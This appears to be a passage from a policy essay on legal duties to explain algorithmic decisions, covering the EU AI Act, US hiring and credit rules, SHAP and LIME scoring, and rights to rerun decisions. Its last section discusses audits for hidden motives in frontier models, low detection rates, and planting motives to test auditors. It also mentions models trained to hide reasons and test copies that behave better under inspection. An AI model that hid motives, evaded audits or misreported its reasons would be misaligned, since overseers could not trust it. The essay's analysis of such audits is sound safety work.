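The EU AI Act places duties on both developers and employers. It classifies software that filters job applications as high-risk, along with credit scoring and certain other uses. Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make its operation transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Developers must show that they meet this and other requirements before putting a system on the market, so Article 13 comes closer than any of the US rules to making interpretability a condition of sale. For hiring software, though, developers assess their own compliance.

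An employer can "interpret" a score without knowing why an applicant received it. For example, it can interpret a score of 61 if it knows that the score ranks candidates by predicted job performance and is less reliable for people who have changed careers. The Act requires the instructions to include information relevant to explaining outputs, but only "where applicable", so a vendor could argue that no such information is available for its system.

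Article 86 gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the employer of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the decision was based on the system's output and significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 still applies if a recruiter considered the ranking carefully. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

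A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also postponed Article 13, but apparently not Article 86. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal delayed only the parts of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set out duties for their developers and deployers, and Article 86 is in a later chapter on remedies. On that wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But an applicant would have trouble using it before December 2027, because the rules that make hiring software high-risk would not yet apply, and the vendor would have no duty under Article 13 to give the employer the information it needs to answer her.

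### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

The Act doesn't name an explanation method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which of ten post-hoc methods would suit it best. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Robustness here means that similar cases get similar explanations and that nobody can easily manipulate them. A legal expert on the team then judged which properties each article requires. For Article 86, the score is

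$$S = \frac{F + R + C}{3}$$

where F, R and C are the method's ratings for faithfulness, robustness and brevity, converted to a scale with a maximum of 1. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, gets 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which gives a score of 0.8. The same calculation for LIME gives 0.4, because its explanations can vary from run to run and are easy to manipulate. SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14 (the latter covers human oversight), with 0.84, and for the technical documentation that developers must prepare, with 0.76.

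These scores are a rough guide to choosing a method. Sovrano and colleagues based them on published research, starting from ChatGPT estimates that they revised, and did not test explanations on real hiring or credit systems. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance. SHAP's top mark for faithfulness also assumes exact calculations, and the faster approximations can be less faithful.

A high score doesn't mean that an explanation helps the applicant either. Shapley values can mislead readers, as in the fever and cough example. Anchors came second for Article 86, with a score of 0.68, largely because its explanations are short, but they can leave out other reasons for a refusal.

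### The same rejection under each set of rules

For the applicant who scored 61, the rules compare as follows:

| Rules | Do they apply? | What she can find out | What the employer may need from the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado statute | Yes, if the ranking materially influenced the decision | The software's role, and the types and sources of data | Types and sources of data |
| Colorado's August draft | Same as the statute | Also the principal reasons and her score, unless a federal notice replaces the state's | Which facts lowered her score |
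| California | Only if the employer is covered and the software substantially replaced human judgment | How the software processed her data, its output and how the employer used it | How the model handled her data |
| US credit rule | No, it covers only credit | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, in principle, but hard to use before December 2027 | The software's role and the main elements of the decision | Which facts lowered her score |

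The employer can explain the software's role from its own records. It knows that it interviewed the top ten and whether a recruiter could override the ranking. It usually can't explain the score, because the vendor has the model. If the model isn't interpretable, the vendor may not know the reasons either and would have to run a method such as SHAP.

The vendor could supply a list of the main factors behind every score. The employer could then give the applicant reasons but would not know whether they were true, which matters especially if a language model wrote them. To check the reasons, the employer needs permission to rerun the software on altered versions of the application. Colorado's August draft requires accurate reasons but doesn't explicitly require the vendor to allow such tests.

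In the EU, she may also have the same GDPR right to an explanation as CK if no person was meaningfully involved in rejecting her.

### Laws on frontier models

Separate laws cover the most capable general-purpose models, and none of the main ones requires developers to show, before release, that anyone understands how a model produces its outputs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on safety plans and incident reports.

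Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models. The code mentions transparency into a model's written reasoning as one example of an emerging safety measure, but companies can choose others. A developer could therefore meet these rules by testing the model's behaviour, adding security measures and limiting its use, without examining its internal activations.

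SB 53 could indirectly require interpretability work, because a large developer has to follow its own published framework. If a company promised in its framework to examine a model's activations before release, it would have to do so. But the company decides what to promise, and it can later remove the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons.

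## Whether developers should be required to explain

The table compares the nine cases. Its third column uses the four questions introduced at the start: what an output means, why an item received it, what would change it, and whether it was right.

| Case | What people did not understand | Question the explanation answered | How anyone checked it | Who had to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FLoC cohorts | What a cohort's members had in common | None | Google tested cohorts only for sensitive browsing | Nobody |
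| Threshold trees | Why an item is in its cluster | Why, and what would change it | The tree forms the clusters, so its rule is exact | Nobody |
| Clio's named clusters | What the conversations in a cluster are about | What it means | Artificial conversations with known topics, and review by hand | Nobody |
| COMPAS | What raised a defendant's score | None from the owner; a rule list would answer "why" | Researchers compared predictions with later arrests | Nobody |
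| CK's credit score | Why the operator refused her | Why | Courts looked into it after she complained | The credit agency |
| Denials of housing and food aid | Which facts stood in the way | Why, but often not what would change it | A program applied the rules to changed facts | Nobody, in the experiment |
| Language models' self-explanations | Why a model gave its answer | Why | Researchers changed the question and observed the answer | Nobody |
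| Activations put into words | What an internal state represents | What it means | Researchers rebuilt or altered the state | Nobody |
| Colorado's law | What part software played in a rejection | The software's role; under the draft rules, also why | The attorney general can investigate | The employer, with information from the vendor |

The explanations that researchers tested most thoroughly were voluntary. Where the law requires an explanation, people usually question whether it is true only after a complaint. In the most informative tests, someone changed an input or an internal state and observed what happened. No explanation was enough by itself to show whether an output was right.

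### Explanations as a means of self-advocacy

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model for evaluating teachers and used its results to help decide whom to fire. Teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why their colleagues had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to argue that people have a right to explanations from institutions that hold power over them and that they can't realistically avoid. She argues that people need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives to meet them, and challenge mistakes. She calls this informed self-advocacy.

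Vredenburgh points out that most people would not know what to do with evidence that something went wrong. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father filed a complaint, but his father was a retired lawyer. Someone who hears that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not realise that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this is doubtful. She also needs the employer's reasons for using the score.

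Vredenburgh asks for a general description of the rules for making decisions and the reasons for them, but doesn't think every person needs a detailed account of their own case. The proposal also includes free experts, such as caseworkers, to help people use the description. For example, the Australian government used an algorithm to find welfare recipients who owed it money. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so the government wrongly demanded money from people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could correct these mistakes without knowing how the algorithm had handled their own file.

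Other philosophers reject a general right of this kind. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have good reason to want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and would judge the systems by their outcomes instead. The benefit denials support part of this criticism, since a true explanation can still lead a family to another refusal. But an applicant whose file contains somebody else's debt needs information about her own case, even if the lender's model produces good outcomes overall.

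Another argument for requiring explanations is that developers will find mistakes in their systems when they have to explain them. Developers have already done this several times without being legally required to. LIME exposed a text classifier's reliance on the word "Posting", and descriptions of activations led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data. However, Huang and Grote cite researchers who see explanations as a final sanity check and consider it more efficient to clean the data or detect unfamiliar inputs. A duty to explain might improve a careless developer's system, but a duty to test it could do so more directly.

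### Accuracy without an explanation

Medicine provides a strong argument against a general duty to explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would prevent its return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Trials are therefore better evidence of whether a treatment works than an explanation is.

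The same may be true of diagnostic software. Suppose 1,000 people in a screening programme have a disease. A black-box model detects it in 95% of them and an interpretable model in 90%. Requiring the interpretable model would leave another 50 people undiagnosed.

This argument works only if someone has measured accuracy properly. Lenders have trouble doing this because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. A model could reject thousands of reliable borrowers without any of these mistakes appearing in the lender's records.

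Even a correct prediction can be dangerous if people use it for the wrong purpose. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A doctor who used it to decide who could go home might have killed them. Testing the network on more of the same records would have confirmed the prediction, but someone who could read the network would have noticed the problem. A trial of the actual decision could also have exposed it, but without good safeguards the trial would have put patients at risk first.

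Doctors also have to decide when to trust the software. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make a doctor and an AI system more accurate together. But in the apartment-price experiments, showing people a model's workings made them worse at correcting its mistakes, which is a reason to test the claim in each setting. The medical argument seems right where trials have tested the software in actual use. It is much weaker for credit and hiring, where such trials are rare and a rejected person has a right to contest the result.

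### The comparison with human decisions

People can't fully explain their own decisions either. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant and sincerely give another reason. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. The paper cites a review that found prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, although most of them try hard to be impartial.

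Zerilli and colleagues support some right to an explanation, but they object to demands for a system's inner workings. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday because she is saving for a house, we understand her decision without knowing anything about her neurons. They think explanations of automated decisions should be at a similar level. They criticise a 2018 report in which a UK House of Lords committee was willing to accept less accurate systems in law, medicine and finance in return for technical transparency.

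In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that both people and machines are opaque, but thinks machine opacity is more worrying. The hidden processes in human minds are similar from person to person and have changed slowly, so we know roughly what mistakes to expect. AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly. A model might discriminate in a way that no loan officer has, and then produce an ordinary-sounding reason for its decision.

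Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, notes that lawyers can cross-examine a person but not an algorithm, and that an algorithm can make the same decision thousands of times. One mistake can so affect far more people. But we can run a model again with one fact changed, which we can't do with a loan officer, who will remember the first application. This suggests that a higher standard for machines should include more testing, as well as any explanations of their decisions.

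### Fairness, safety and the reasons for a design

Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), questions whether the "black box problem" is as important as people assume. People who ask for an interpretable system usually want something else, such as decisions that are justified or that don't discriminate. If we treat interpretability as the goal, we may overlook better ways to get these things. ProPublica, for example, found COMPAS's unequal error rates without seeing its formula, and made a mistake only when it tried to explain the scores.

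This is a good reason for a law to state its purpose before choosing a kind of explanation. But an individual usually can't compare thousands of decisions the way ProPublica did. An inspector also needs some idea of what to look for, and an explanation can provide one even if it is too unreliable to prove anything.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) takes a position between these camps. It distinguishes between a model whose rules people can't follow and one whose rules they can follow but can't see the reason for. Suppose a lender publishes a table in which applying after midnight takes ten points off an applicant's score. Applicants can see exactly what lowered their scores, but not why late applications predict missed payments or whether it is fair to count them. People usually judge such a rule by intuition. Machine learning is valuable partly because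 it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, so people often can't judge its rules this way.

For this reason, Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built a model, including which alternatives they rejected and what limited their choices. Huang and Grote mention a health-care system that used predicted costs to estimate how much care patients needed. A patient who has had little access to treatment will have low past costs even if she is seriously ill. An explanation of her score could correctly list every factor behind the predicted cost without revealing this problem, but the developer's record of why it chose to predict costs could reveal it.

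Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly argue that showing why a decision is correct would serve the aims of transparency better than revealing how the algorithm works. Public authorities also have a democratic reason to give such justifications. Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them.

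A record of the design process can show that a developer was careful, but not that its choices were good. The developer could also write its reasons afterwards. Selbst and Barocas's proposal would work best if developers had to record their choices before they knew the results, and if an outsider could compare the record with how the system performed.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The procedure in CK's case addresses much of this objection, because an authority or court can examine the secret part without publishing it. Testing a system with changed inputs reveals even less, as long as the number of tests is limited.

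Gaming means changing what a model measures without changing what the decision-maker cares about. A university might build a sports centre to rise in a ranking without improving its students' welfare. Vredenburgh proposes telling people what generally causes the desired outcome. If an applicant learns that lower debt makes borrowers more likely to repay, and pays off a loan, the lender has lost nothing. This works less well for fraud detection, because an explanation could help criminals avoid being caught, so a specialist or regulator may have to do the checking instead.

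### A duty to use an interpretable model where it performs as well

This duty would make the most difference for scores based on a modest number of meaningful facts. With a published rule list, a defendant could find a typing error in his file and work out whether it changed his score. The duty would do little for language models, because no fully readable alternative performs as well.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, agree with Rudin that post-hoc explanations are of little use to lawmakers, and call them "fool's gold". But they warn that an interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate, and want lawmakers to face that trade-off openly. A duty that applies only when an interpretable model performs as well as the alternative avoids the trade-off, but leaves open how much accuracy an explanation is worth.

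A regulator could check compliance only if it had suitable data. The Broward study measured accuracy on 721 test defendants, and with that many, chance affects the result by about 1.8 percentage points. Reducing this to a quarter of a point would take about 36,000 defendants, although comparing two models on the same people can require fewer if the models mostly agree.

The direct cost is the search for an interpretable alternative, which is small for a lender with good data. Vendors would lose more, since customers might not pay for a short list of rules. A vendor could comply only in form by spending a year on its black box and an afternoon on the interpretable model, then reporting that the black box performed better. It could also offer a short rule such as "refuse if the stability index is below 40", where another black box calculates the index. Both tricks would be harder if the regulator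 withheld some test data and let outside researchers submit models, much as FICO did in its competition.

### A duty to explain each decision on request

EU law and US credit rules already require explanations in some cases. An explanation of an individual decision can show an applicant which fact to check and whether it is worth applying again. Vredenburgh thinks the duty to explain should depend on what is at stake. She defends requiring reasons for every refusal of credit, but for a single employer's hiring decision she would often wait for evidence of discrimination before requiring them. That would save employers work, but rejected applicants might never learn about a mistake that affected only them.

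The cost of requiring explanations seems manageable. According to Stewart, European companies receive two to five requests for personal data a year per 1,000 people, and each costs €15 to €50 to answer. A company with data on a million people would spend between €30,000 and €250,000 a year. Requests for explanations could cost more, especially if many rejected people asked, but lenders have long given reasons on a large scale.

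Making sure the explanations are true and complete is harder. A company can send boilerplate, give only one of several reasons for a refusal, or train a language model to leave out embarrassing reasons. The duty would be much stronger if companies had to list every reason that was enough by itself for a refusal, and if inspectors regularly reran the system to test a random sample of its explanations, without waiting for complaints.

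### A duty to pass documentation to deployers

The EU AI Act and Colorado's law both include versions of this duty. Documentation is most useful for explaining what an output means. For example, the developer of COMPAS could have told judges, in one clear sentence in the instructions, that its scores did not depend on the seriousness of the current offence.

The documents should cover at least what the system predicts, which people the developer tested it on, how often it was wrong for different groups, and which alternatives the developer considered. Huang and Grote describe a division of labour in which experts establish that a model is reliable and everyone else receives assurance that the experts have done so. This division is realistic because an employer can't repeat all of a vendor's tests.

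Writing the documents costs little per customer because the vendor does it once for each version. A deployer can check some of the claims against its own results, and a regulator can ask for the original test data. But the vendor could easily comply with vague sentences such as "accuracy may vary between populations". Even detailed documentation may leave out the most important information. Google published a full technical account of FLoC, but readers still could not learn from it what the members of any cohort had in common.

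Documentation doesn't tell a rejected applicant why she was rejected either. Colorado's draft rules leave this gap open. A law could close it by requiring vendors, in every contract, to disclose the main factors behind each score and allow them to be tested.

### A right to rerun the decision

In March 2026 Stewart proposed letting people test the system that rejected them. A person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test copy of the same version of the model. She could submit up to 50 altered applications and see the score, its margin of uncertainty and her percentile for each, but nothing about the model's internals. For the most serious decisions, the company would automatically run a standard set of tests covering characteristics such as age and sex.

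Stewart gives the example of Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant who scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The higher score wouldn't automatically reverse the rejection, but it would give her grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. A shift of more than 15 percentile points would also be grounds for an appeal.

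Like the "what if" questions that Huang and Grote propose, these tests let Maria choose which facts to change. Fifty tests would cover all 31 combinations of five protected characteristics, if each characteristic had only one alternative value. With such tests, the family that applied for public housing could have found out that lower assets alone would not be enough.

To support the proposal, Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. In those that had ended, complainants with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 without access. No complainant succeeded with a detailed explanation but no such access. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS although the defendant could not find out how it had weighted the facts about him.

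These figures are weak evidence that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers tend to take cases they expect to win, and companies often settle when damaging evidence emerges. Stewart alone classified the cases. Complainants counted as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with a strong case can usually do that, so the comparison partly measures how strong the cases already were.

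A rerun also can't show whether the model's original decision was right, only what the model responds to, as Freiesleben and colleagues argue about counterfactuals. Its results are hard to interpret if the system gives different answers to the same input, as language models often do. If a model rejects an application 80% of the time and approves it 20% of the time, two runs with nothing changed would give different decisions 32% of the time. Maria would have to repeat each test and would soon use up her 50 attempts. She would also still need to know what to test, so Vredenburgh's argument for reasons and free experts applies here too.

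Stewart estimates that the testing system would add less than 10% to the cost of deployment. This rough estimate assumes that few people would use the system, based on US credit reports, where 200 million consumers file about 8 million disputes a year. A small employer would depend on its vendor to provide the test copy.

A dishonest company could make the test copy behave better than the real system, like a car that reduces its emissions only during an inspection. Stewart would have regulators run unannounced tests with unusual changes, and would require companies to keep records for three years. Regulators could also send invented applications through the normal channel and compare the results with the test copy's. Because others can repeat the tests, this duty is easier to enforce than a duty to give reasons. It seems the most useful addition to existing law for high-stakes decisions about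 individuals, if people can get help with the tests.

### A duty to show interpretability evidence before releasing a frontier model

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that it is unacceptable for humanity to remain ignorant of how powerful AI systems work. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. But he opposed requiring companies to examine their models this way at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should make them do. He preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

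The following month Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several. Šekrst and Geld's October 2026 proposals for audits address the quality of the evidence but would not by themselves make a model's release depend on it.

Hill's argument gives a reason to want more than behavioural tests for these models. If a model's hidden processes could lead to dangerous behaviour that its ordinary answers don't reveal, looking inside might provide a warning. The difficulty is that a clean result currently means little. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden motive, and an audit finds nothing. If such audits never raise false alarms but find only 15% of hidden motives, the best rate in Anthropic's test without the training data, the chance falls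 only to about 8.6%:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 0.086$$

A law that required an audit to find no problems before release would delay releases without providing much assurance. It would also reward developers for choosing tools that find no problems. The developer controls the model's activations, so a regulator could check the result only if it or an independent auditor had access to the model. That access creates security risks, and qualified auditors are probably scarce.

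A more useful duty would require developers to measure how well their audits work. Outside experts could plant hidden motives in some copies of a model without telling the auditors which ones. The developer would then publish how often the auditors found the motives and how often they raised a false alarm. The experts would have to choose the motives, because a developer could pick ones that are easy to find. Training the copies would add to the cost, and a planted motive may differ from one that develops by itself. But regulators would know how much to trust an audit that found nothing, and they could require such a result before release if the detection rate became high enough.
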